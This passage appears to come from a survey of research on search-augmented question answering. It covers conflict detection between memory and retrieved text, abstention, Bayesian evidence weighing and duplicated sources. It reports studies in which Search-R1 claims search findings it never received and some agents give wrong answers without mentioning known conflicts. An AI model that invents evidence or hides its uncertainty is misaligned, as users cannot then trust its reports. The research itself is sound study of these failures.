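The agent correctly answered a question about the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan in one of four runs without searching and in all four runs with searching, an estimated gain of 75 percentage points. Most gains were far smaller. On 400 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, searching raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, but the model processed an average of 6,829 tokens (word fragments), up from 1,069. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, the average gain was 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points after correcting for the randomness of individual runs.

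The gain from search therefore varies widely between questions, but none of the tested methods could predict where it would be large. Ning and colleagues asked a language model to forecast its chance of success with and without search, then corrected the forecasts using past results. The corrected forecasts and several simpler predictors each explained less than 2% of the variation in gain. The uncorrected forecasts did worse than assuming the average gain for every question. Training on up to 1,100 questions from the same agent and search engine raised the best figure only to 0.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

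The corrected forecasts were more useful for predicting whether the agent would succeed. Their error was 16.2% lower than the error from assuming the average success rate for every question. Nearly all of that improvement came from better estimates of how hard each question was. Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help much in predicting gain, because a model that can't answer it from memory may not be able to answer it by searching either. The predictors were fairly simple and used only text and the model's stated forecasts, not the internal states that SPARK's gates use, so a better signal may exist.

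One signal is whether the model gives the same answer twice. Ning and colleagues tried a rule that accepts the answer if two attempts without search agree, and searches otherwise. The attempts agreed 65% of the time. Skipping searches saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two attempts used 2,210, and accuracy was 1.9 points lower than with always searching. The rule also can't detect a confident false memory, because a model that firmly recalls Small will answer Small both times.

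Searching every time uses more tokens and can also make answers worse. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) stopped the agent Search-R1 before each of its searches and had it answer with the information it had so far. In an exploratory set of 200 questions, 143 of its 523 searches (27.3%) came when it could already answer correctly. On ten questions, it had a right answer at an earlier stop but finished with a wrong one.

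### Writing out both sides

Once results arrive, the agent has to notice any disagreement, and disagreements are common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. The model's own recalled answer can also conflict with the passages, but in ordinary RAG the model usually doesn't state that answer, so it can't be compared with them.

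CARE-RAG, the method in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025), makes the model write its recalled answers down. It has four stages:

1. **Recall.** The model answers the question $q$ without any passages, giving $a_0$. It then sees its earlier answers and has to offer a different one, several times over. Together these form the memory evidence $E_p = \{a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}\}$.
2. **Condense.** The model reduces the retrieved passages to the claims that bear on the question, called $E_c$.
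3. **Compare.** A small detector model, $\mathcal{M}_c$, reads the question and both sets of evidence. It returns a conflict flag $\delta$, which is 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise, and a written reason $r$:

$$(\delta, r) = \mathcal{M}_c(q, E_p, E_c)$$

4. **Answer.** The main model receives everything, including the flag and the reason. Without a conflict it relies mainly on the passages. With one, it has to weigh both sides and state any doubt that remains.

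For the *Saddle Rash* question, the model might first answer "Brendon Small" and then, when asked for another answer, "Loren Bouchard". The condensed evidence would include the fact that Bouchard created the show, and the detector should report that the model's first answer conflicts with it. The method can thus reveal conflicts within the model's memory as well as between memory and the passages. But the prompt requires a different answer each time, so the model may also produce alternatives it would never have given unprompted. Several answers in $E_p$ are therefore weak evidence that the model is really unsure.

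On Natural Questions, CARE-RAG raised the exact-match score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 40.3% with ordinary RAG to 63.9%. Only a small part of that gain came from detecting conflicts, since removing the comparison stage lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.7 points across three question sets and two models. Condensing the passages may matter more, but the experiment meant to measure this gives exactly the same scores as the model without retrieval, so it apparently removed the passages altogether.

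Final scores also don't show how often the detector is right. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports detection results for a similar component that compares pairs of documents. On contradictions the researchers had inserted, it missed about one conflict in seven, and its F1, which reflects both missed conflicts and false alarms, was 88.7%. On documents with naturally occurring ambiguity, F1 fell to 83.4%. Real search results are probably more like the second test.

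### Putting a number on disagreement

A yes-or-no flag treats a slight inconsistency and a flat contradiction alike. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, instead calculate how uncertain the retrieved passages leave the answer. A small language model lists the candidate answers in the passages, merges different wordings of the same answer, and scores how strongly each passage supports each candidate. If passage $i$ gives candidate $j$ a score of $e_{ij}$, and there are $M$ candidates, then:

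$$S_i = M + \sum_j e_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{S_i}, \qquad u_i = \frac{M}{S_i}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is passage $i$'s support for candidate $j$, and $u_i$ is the passage's ignorance, the part that supports no particular candidate. For each passage, the support for all candidates plus the ignorance adds up to 1. An irrelevant passage has scores of zero, so its ignorance is 1 and it supports no answer.

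The method then combines passages in pairs. For passages 1 and 2, the conflict $K$ adds up the products of their support for different candidates, and the uncertainty $U$ is:

$$K = \sum_{r \neq s} b_{1r}\,b_{2s}, \qquad U = u_1 u_2 + \lambda K$$

The setting $\lambda$ (default 0.6) determines how much of the conflict becomes uncertainty. The system divides the remainder, $1 - U$, among the candidates in proportion to their non-conflicting support. It answers directly if the final $U$ is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if $U$ is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if $U$ is higher.

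Suppose there are two candidates for Loren Bouchard's birth date, October 10, 1969, and April 12, 1970, and that any passage supporting a date gives it a score of 8, a number made up for this example. The passage's support for that date is then 0.8, and its ignorance is 0.2.

| What the two passages support | Conflict $K$ | Uncertainty $U$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the 1969 date | 0 | 0.04 | Answer directly |
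| One supports each date | 0.64 | 0.42 | Explain the disagreement |
| Neither supports a date | 0 | 1 | Abstain |

The second row mistakenly uses the 1970 date, which belongs to the skater Sylvain Bouchard. If the scoring model detected this, it would give that biography a score of zero, uncertainty would drop to 0.20, and the system would answer directly. The uncertainty calculation therefore depends on how accurately the model reads the biographies.

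The order of the passages also affects the result. Suppose two passages support the 1969 date and one supports the 1970 date. If the 1970 passage comes second, the formulas give a final uncertainty of 0.22 and the system answers directly. If it comes last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement, although the evidence is the same.

Hossain and colleagues tested the method on questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence from CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34.8% of its answers, compared with 45.3% for the strongest competing method and 68.4% for ordinary RAG. It properly explained the disagreement in 51.2% of cases, compared with 35.2% for that competitor. On MuSiQue, where the evidence did not conflict, it abstained on only 5.2% of questions and scored within a point of the best method.

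EvidentialRAG estimates uncertainty by comparing retrieved sources with each other, ignoring the model's own answer. If every passage repeats the same error, the estimate is low even when the model remembers the correct answer. CARE-RAG would at least flag that case. The next section covers how to weigh the model's memory against the sources once a conflict is found.

### When the search has no answer

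Sometimes the results contain no rival answer. A search tool normally returns its closest matches even when nothing in its collection answers the query, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool reports that a search has failed. They took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, and removed every passage containing the answer from the tool's results. The tool then returned either its usual irrelevant passages or a short message that it had found nothing reliable and that the collection might lack the information.

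The table gives the results on HotpotQA for six of the seven agents. The last two columns describe runs with the message. For some agents, the outcomes add up to less than 100% because some runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Abstained, usual passages | Abstained, message | Wrong answer | Right answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3% | 97.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
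| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 80.3% | 15.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 45.0% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 95.0% | 4.3% |

The message worked very well for the two Qwen models and fairly well for Haiku, whose abstention rate on Natural Questions rose only from 15.6% to 34.2%. It had little effect on the seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Natural Questions, raising its abstention rate from 4.7% to 7.4%.

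Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. This isn't always a mistake, since Opus was right almost as often as it was wrong, and the facts were missing only because the researchers had removed them. The instructions told the agents to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer, and a model that remembers the answer arguably can. But a user who expects an answer based on sources can't tell right recollections from wrong ones, because the agents present both the same way.

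A stricter instruction, to answer "unknown" whenever the results held no supporting evidence, raised the two models' average abstention rate to about 17%. But on Natural Questions, it mostly suppressed Opus's correct answers. Right answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong ones fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. The scoring matched text strings and sometimes marked correct answers wrong, so the true balance may differ somewhat, but Opus did not abstain only on questions where its memory was wrong.

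Search-R1 responded to the message by searching more, and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning included a finding that it had never received. For example, after four failed searches in a row, it wrote that it had found that the father of Laertes is Polonius. That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it. Search-R1's training rewarded only answers that matched the benchmark's, never "unknown", a problem discussed in a later section.

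The wording of the message mattered for the three agents that responded to it. On average they abstained 79.5% of the time after a bare code for "no result", 83.7% after the explanation, and 92.5% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". When the usual irrelevant passages appeared under a warning of low confidence, they abstained only 29.2% of the time, against 24.4% with no warning. The agents apparently treated the passages as evidence as long as they could see them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that search made models worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, but that they abstained much more often when the results contained direct evidence that no answer existed.

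In these tests the researchers told the tool which questions it couldn't answer, but a real tool has to identify them itself. A quick detector based on search scores reported failure on 16% of Qwen3-8B's unanswerable questions in Natural Questions and 37% in HotpotQA. A language model that judged the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also reported failure on about 30% of the questions the tool could answer. Each of these false alarms can lead an agent that obeys the message to miss a question it would have answered correctly.

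### Keeping the conflict in view until the end

An agent can notice a contradiction halfway through a search and still give a confident wrong answer. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Task Matters*, scores three behaviours across whole trajectories: *Identify* (recognising a conflict or gap), *Solve* (doing something about it) and *Escalate* (telling the user about remaining uncertainty).

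They used a controlled test and a natural one. In the controlled test, the agent received a question with two passages that contradicted each other, and in a matched control it received the same question with two passages that agreed. In the natural test, agents worked on long tasks from BrowseComp, GAIA (a test of general assistants) and MoNaCo (whose questions draw on dozens of documents). The conflict set for the natural test contained questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory and stood by when asked again. The control set contained questions that it answered correctly or had no firm belief about.

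GPT-5 acted as the judge. For run $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if the question belongs to the conflict set, and $\hat g_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that the agent recognised a specific conflict or missing fact before its final message. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged runs that belong to the conflict set, recall $R$ is the share of conflict-set runs that the judge flagged, and Identify is their F1:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i \hat g_i g_i}{\sum_i \hat g_i}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i \hat g_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i}, \qquad \text{Identify} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

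An agent that voices doubt about everything has low precision, and one that never does has low recall. The other two measures are:

$$\text{Solve} = \frac{\sum_i b_i \hat g_i}{\sum_i \hat g_i}, \qquad \text{Escalate} = \frac{\sum_{i \in D_+} a_i (1 - c_i)}{\sum_{i \in D_+} (1 - c_i)}$$

In Solve, $b_i$ is 1 if the agent used a tool after recognising the problem, never repeated an identical tool call and finished with an answer. In Escalate, $D_+$ is the conflict set, $c_i$ is 1 if the final answer is right, and $a_i$ is 1 if the agent admits a specific uncertainty in its final message. Escalate is therefore the share of wrong answers that came with such an admission. If an agent gets 16 conflict questions wrong and names the disagreement in 4 of those answers, it scores 25%.

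Solve measures whether an agent tries to resolve the conflict, not whether it succeeds. An agent passes if it runs one more search, even an irrelevant one, but fails if it settles the conflict by rereading what it already has. For Escalate, the judge counts only a named alternative or disagreement, so an agent that honestly answers "I don't know" gets no credit.

The study tested five configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the search loop. The table shows their results on GAIA's conflict questions.

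| Harness and model | Questions | Accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra, Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 93 | 16.1% | 57.3% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 81.8% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 49 | 51.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 63.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 53.8% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 16.7% |

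Several of these samples are very small. Claude Code got about two of its eleven questions wrong, so its 50% for Escalate probably means one admission. The OpenHands result is firmer because it covers about 24 wrong answers, none of which included an admission.

The clearest case of a lost conflict is Claude Code on BrowseComp. Over 116 conflict questions, it scored 90.0% on Identify and 37.9% on Solve. It got roughly 52 of those questions wrong and never mentioned the uncertainty in its wrong answers. Across all agents and benchmarks, Escalate fell as accuracy rose, from about 38% among the least accurate agents to under 10% among the most accurate. This trend is based on fewer than 20 combinations of agent and benchmark. Strong agents may also fail on different kinds of questions than weak agents do.

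Sun and colleagues then located mentions of the gold answer in runs that ended wrong, and mentions of the model's wrong recalled answer in runs that ended right. Both were most frequent in the first tenth of the run, which is the first two steps of a twenty-step search. Some agents therefore mentioned the right answer early but still ended with a wrong one. But a mention doesn't show that the agent noticed a contradiction, since it may list the right name among several candidates without seeing that it conflicts with anything. The early peak in recalled answers is also unsurprising, because no search results have arrived at the start of a run.

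A short addition to the instructions changed what agents reported. It asked them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name what disagreed with what, and to state any remaining uncertainty while still giving an answer. On MoNaCo's conflict questions the effects were:

| Model | Escalate before | Escalate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
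| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

Most of these models could evidently report a conflict when asked to, although on BrowseComp the added instruction raised Claude's Escalate score only from zero to 3.9%. It is less certain that the instruction reduced accuracy. Across five configurations and three benchmarks, accuracy on conflict questions fell in 9 of 15 cases, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 1. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the original and changed instructions were larger than chance would produce.

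Comparing conflict and control questions has another weakness in the natural setting because the two sets contain different questions. Claude Code scored higher on BrowseComp's conflict set than on its control set (55.2% against 44.0%), but the conflict questions may simply have been easier. Questions also belong to the conflict set because of what the model believed beforehand, even if the agent never found the contrary evidence, so a low Identify score can reflect either a failed search or a failure to notice the contradiction.

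The controlled test avoids both problems. Accuracy fell from 39–65% with agreeing passages to 3–7% with contradictory ones. The test left out Claude Code, whose model gave no stable answers from memory on those questions. GPT-5's judgments are imperfect in both settings. They matched the majority of three human annotators on 70% of Identify labels and 72% of Escalate labels in a sample weighted towards hard cases.

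*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) describes a more direct way to find where a model stops mentioning a conflict. It takes questions that all five tested models repeatedly answer correctly from memory, adds a conflicting text, and asks for an answer with a short justification. Regardless of whether the answer is correct, a judge then checks the reasoning and the justification separately for any mention of the conflict.

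## When retrieved evidence should replace a recalled answer

Once an agent has noticed a conflict, it has to decide which answer to give. Probability theory supplies a simple rule for this, but the rule is hard to apply because it depends on quantities that current systems estimate badly.

### A rule from Bayes' theorem

Let $A$ be the answer the model recalls, $B$ the answer on a retrieved page, and $E$ the event that the search returns that page. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $B$ after the page has turned up:

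$$P(B \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(E)}$$

The same formula holds for $A$. Dividing one by the other removes $P(E)$:

$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

The new odds of $B$ against $A$ equal the old odds from memory multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more likely the page is to turn up if $B$ is true than if $A$ is.

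Suppose a user asks who created *Saddle Rash*. The model's memory gives Brendon Small ($A$) a probability of 70%, Loren Bouchard ($B$) 10%, and everyone else together 20%. A page naming Bouchard turns up with probability 0.8 if Bouchard created the show and 0.05 if someone else did. All these numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and Bouchard's new probability is:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.8}{0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 0.64$$

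| What the model has | Small | Bouchard | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| One page naming Bouchard | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| That page and a copy of it | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Two independent pages naming Bouchard | 3% | 97% | 1% |
| One page that an attacker would have planted whatever the truth | 70% | 10% | 20% |

The copy adds no evidence because, once the first page exists, a copy is equally likely to appear whether that page is right or wrong. The planted page is also equally likely to appear whether its answer is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of Bouchard stays at 10%, even though the page happens to be correct.

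A page should change the answer when its likelihood ratio for the new answer over the old one exceeds the odds from memory in favor of the old answer. Here the ratio is 16 and the odds are 7 to 1, so the answer should change. If the probabilities from memory had been 90% for Small and 5% for Bouchard, the odds would have been 18 to 1, and Small would have stayed narrowly ahead, at 51% to 46%.

The agent can also abstain. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of $2q - 1$, so answering is better than abstaining only if $q$ is above one half. If a wrong answer scored −3, the threshold would be 75%, and an agent with a 64% chance of being right should look for a second page before answering.

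The agent has to estimate each number in the example. The 70% is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The 0.05 is the probability that a wrong page like this one turns up, which depends on how reliable the source is. If it were 0.20, Bouchard would reach only 31% and Small would stay ahead with 54%.

Dates affect the calculation too. Suppose $B$ was the right answer until recently, as often happens with officeholders. Old pages giving $B$ stay online, so a search might find one with probability 0.4 even if $B$ is no longer true. Finding such a page raises the probability of $B$ only from 10% to 18%. A model's memory also dates from its training, so the model should lower its confidence in any fact that may have changed since then.

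The page must also answer the user's question. A search for Loren Bouchard's birth date might return a biography of the skater Sylvain Bouchard. That biography would be just as likely to appear if Loren had been born on a different date, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence about his birth date, however reliable it is.

### Always following the passage, or weighing both

Many systems skip this calculation and follow whatever the search returns, and there are good reasons to do so. Readers can check a cited page but not a model's recollection. The model may also have no memory of recent events. And when a user uploads a contract and asks for its notice period, the model should give the period stated in the contract, even if most contracts have a different one, though it can point out that the figure looks odd.

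A web page rarely has that authority. Pham and Tran note that in May 2024 a search engine's AI advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages that anyone could trace, but one page was a forum joke and the other was a satirical article.

The table applies both policies to the four combinations of right and wrong memory and evidence.

| Memory | Evidence | Always follow the passage | Weigh both |
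|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer | Right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Mistaken override | Right answer if memory outweighs the passage |
| Wrong | Right | Right answer | Right answer if the passage outweighs memory, otherwise a missed correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong answer, with a source | Abstention or another search, if no answer is likely enough |

Weighing both can therefore produce a wrong answer in the third row, where a confident false memory can outweigh a good passage. The better policy depends on how often each row occurs.

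Pham and Tran turn this into a general argument. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an answer given by the context is right. If a fixed rule scores $S(1)$ on right contexts and $S(0)$ on wrong ones, its average score is a straight line in $\pi$:

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

Suppose a method's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A method that scores 70 on right contexts and −65 on wrong ones would average 56.5 if 90% of contexts are right, but only 2.5 if half are. If $\pi$, the share of right contexts, is known, a system can use whichever rule scores best at that value, so ideally it does at least as well as every fixed rule. This assumes that applications differ only in $\pi$.

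GRACE is a set of test questions in which only the accompanying Wikidata facts change. These facts can be right, missing, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the facts or let the model decide whether to follow them scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that start from memory avoided most of the loss from wrong facts but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

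The test also confirms the weakness of AdaCAD, the decoding method that shifts the model's output further towards the passage the more the passage disagrees with the model's memory. With wrong contexts, the average strength of this shift was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so it didn't indicate which source to trust. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly alone, it gave wrong answers for 69.7% of wrong contexts with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it, mostly because it abstained more without AdaCAD.

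Following the context can still make sense when most contexts are right. As $\pi$ approaches 1, following the context becomes the best policy, and Pham and Tran's system loses its advantage. An agent searching a well-kept company handbook may be close to that point, but one searching the open web for product recommendations probably isn't.

### Estimating confidence in memory

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) extended earlier studies of conflict between memory and documents by testing the same models both when the document was wrong and when the model's memory was wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, each with a document containing the answer, and altered the answer in the document by varying amounts.

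GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time when only its memory was right, and kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time when only the document was right. Claude Opus, the best of the six models tested, had rates of 31.3% and 4.2%. Opus was right 74.3% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of conflict. Llama-3 scored 50%, the same as a model would score if it always followed the document or always relied on its memory.

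The models' choices did shift in the direction the rule requires. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, it became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document. Models were also less likely to accept implausible values. GPT-4o recalled the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, while the reference gave 30 mg. It corrected itself when the document gave 30, and kept its answer of 20 when an altered document gave 3, 12 or 300. But it accepted 45, an overdose close enough to the correct dose to look reasonable. Rejecting implausible values therefore helps against gross errors but does little against subtle ones.

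Wu and colleagues then tried a simple correction in which the model answers with and without the document, and the system keeps the answer with the higher probability. Answers based on a document nearly always have high probabilities, so the better version compares each probability with those of other answers produced the same way. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. When only the recalled answer was right, the system wrongly replaced it in about 21% of cases, down from about 61%. When only the document was right, the system wrongly kept the recalled answer in about 17% of cases, up from about 4%. (The published rates are half as large because they count both kinds of conflict together.) Judged by these two errors alone, the correction improves accuracy only if the document is right in fewer than about three-quarters of conflicts, so it could easily lower accuracy in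 a search system with good sources.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines *situated faithfulness* as answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong. A model's score is the average of its accuracy with right contexts and with wrong ones. A wrong context can't supply an answer the model doesn't know, so a model with 60% closed-book accuracy can score at most (100 + 60)/2 = 80%.

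One way to choose between a recalled answer and a retrieved one is to have the model write an answer from memory and another from the context, then reason about which deserves more confidence. Another is to have a program extract confidence estimates from the model and apply a fixed rule, such as keeping the recalled answer if its confidence exceeds 50%. In a comparison of the two, reasoning worked better for GPT-4o, with gains of up to 24.2 points over simply adding the context to the question, while the fixed rule worked better for Llama-3-8B. A small model may be able to detect that two answers conflict but not to reason soundly about them.

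Pham and Tran's system provides more of the inputs to Bayes' theorem. The model first writes six sets of notes on what it recalls about each fact in the context, because recalled facts tend to recur across the sets while guesses vary. A small trained network converts the notes into calibrated confidence levels. The model then states separately what the context supports and what its memory supports. A second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

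The user can state $\pi$, the expected share of right contexts. If the selector learned from data in which that share was $\pi_0$, the system adjusts the odds of every answer taken from the context:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the selector was trained on data in which a quarter of contexts were right, and it gives such an answer a probability of 40%. If the user expects three-quarters of contexts to be right, the odds rise ninefold, from 2:3 to 6:1, and the probability becomes 86%.

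On GRACE, with $\pi$ set to the true share of correct pages, the system beat the best competing method by up to 26 points and never did significantly worse. This setting favors the system, because a real search agent doesn't know that share. Pham and Tran also developed the system on GRACE.

Results were worse in an outside test. On the questions from Wu and colleagues, 89% of which came with an altered document, the version built on Llama scored −29.1, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. This was 11.1 points better than the same model reading the document normally, but a method that ignored the document and abstained on 62% of questions scored −9.5. The selector was badly calibrated here, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Weighing memory against evidence helps only if the model has useful knowledge of the subject. On questions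 about housing law, which the model mostly answered wrongly from memory, the Qwen version scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary reading.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also represents memory and retrieved text as separate bodies of evidence, whereas the method of Hossain and colleagues compares only the retrieved passages. *ERA* treats memory and retrieved text as independent, which is a convenient simplification. If a model learned its answer from the same page that the search returns, as may happen, agreement between the two does not provide a second confirmation.

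### Counting sources instead of pages

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked annotators why they preferred one answer among conflicting Google results. The most common reason was that most results supported it, ahead of trust in the source and common sense. The date of publication mattered less. Choosing the answer with the most support works if the results are independent, but many web results are not.

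Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. Most of the linked articles were agency stories, articles shared between papers with one owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many matching articles.

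They then gave models false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted them.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
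| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that counted each source once would have about the same figure in all three columns. The two small models treated copies as confirmations and ignored the note. The increases from one report to three copies were not statistically significant for the Gemini models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 90% of the claims false and gave no verdict on the rest, rather than returning to its 64% figure for a single report. It responded as if the shared origin discredited the report, instead of only making the copies redundant.

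A model can recognize that sources share an origin and still fail to allow for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) documents the same gap in medicine, where models give too much weight to several papers about one clinical trial. Instructions help only partly. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to consider source credibility weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model then ranked sources consistently.

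Many related pages are only partly independent. Two reporters may interview the same witness but each make their own mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count when each is right 65% of the time about a yes-or-no fact. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

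The common instruction to count each source once is therefore correct only when the reports are copies. When Shao and colleagues gave it to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for reports with unrelated errors, both models followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. The models were given all the relevant probabilities, which a search agent never has.

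Removing copies before the model reads them is more reliable than asking it to discount them. Metales and colleagues tested this on real articles into which they had inserted claims. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, its acceptance of copied false claims fell from around 60% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell similarly, to 7%, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. Text matching caught none of the copies that a language model had reworded, so they added a test based on the names in each article, which caught most of them. Neither test can detect when separate outlets make the same false claim without copying each other.

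### Conflicts with more than one acceptable answer

The calculation so far assumes that $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, but sometimes they can. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts sort the search results for 458 queries into types, and defined the response each type calls for. Most of the queries had results from Google.

| Type | Example | Queries | Appropriate response |
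|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When the *Titanic* set sail | 161 | Answer directly, without inventing doubt |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving | 115 | Combine the answers, since each can be right in its own setting |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | 62 | Prefer the newest figure |
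| Misinformation | When a television season came out, with one page giving the wrong date | 5 | Ignore the unreliable page |

These conflicts are between pages, but the same distinctions apply when a page conflicts with what the model recalls. If a model recalls that the bus is faster in one city and a page finds that the car is faster in another, it should report both. On a disputed medical question, neither the recalled view nor the retrieved one should replace the other. Only the last two types require choosing one answer over the other, and for outdated information the choice depends more on dates than on reputation.

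Models were only moderately good at telling the types apart, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right type for 65.3% of queries. With an ordinary prompt, models gave the appropriate kind of response 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them the correct type raised this rate by 24 points on average, and having them predict the type first raised it by 9. Predicting the type helped most with conflicting opinions, where it raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode from 36.2% to 73.3%. When there was no conflict, it lowered the rate from 78.4% to 74.7%, and models that look for disagreement sometimes hedge when there is none.

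These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may classify conflicts better. The queries came from collections known to produce disagreement, so the proportion of each conflict type doesn't show how common it is in ordinary searches.

### True evidence for a different question

An agent can give a wrong answer based on a page that contains no errors. For example, an agent asked for the official winner of the Best Picture award finds a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "lazy grounding", which is also their paper's title. The agent uses sound evidence for a related question without checking that it fits the one asked.

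In one experiment, researchers tested three agents on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. For each question, they added true documents about a closely related question with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The average loss was 8.9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch, 8.5 for GPT-5 mini and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi's accuracy on XBench, a set of hard search questions, fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0%. It gave the answer to the related question in 27% of those runs.

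Gemini's average loss was small partly because it gained 9.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where the added documents sometimes supplied a useful clue. It also left many of the documents unopened. In a sample of 100 XBench questions, snippets from the added documents appeared in every run of both agents, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Gemini's resistance may therefore come more from what it chose to read than from how it judged what it read.

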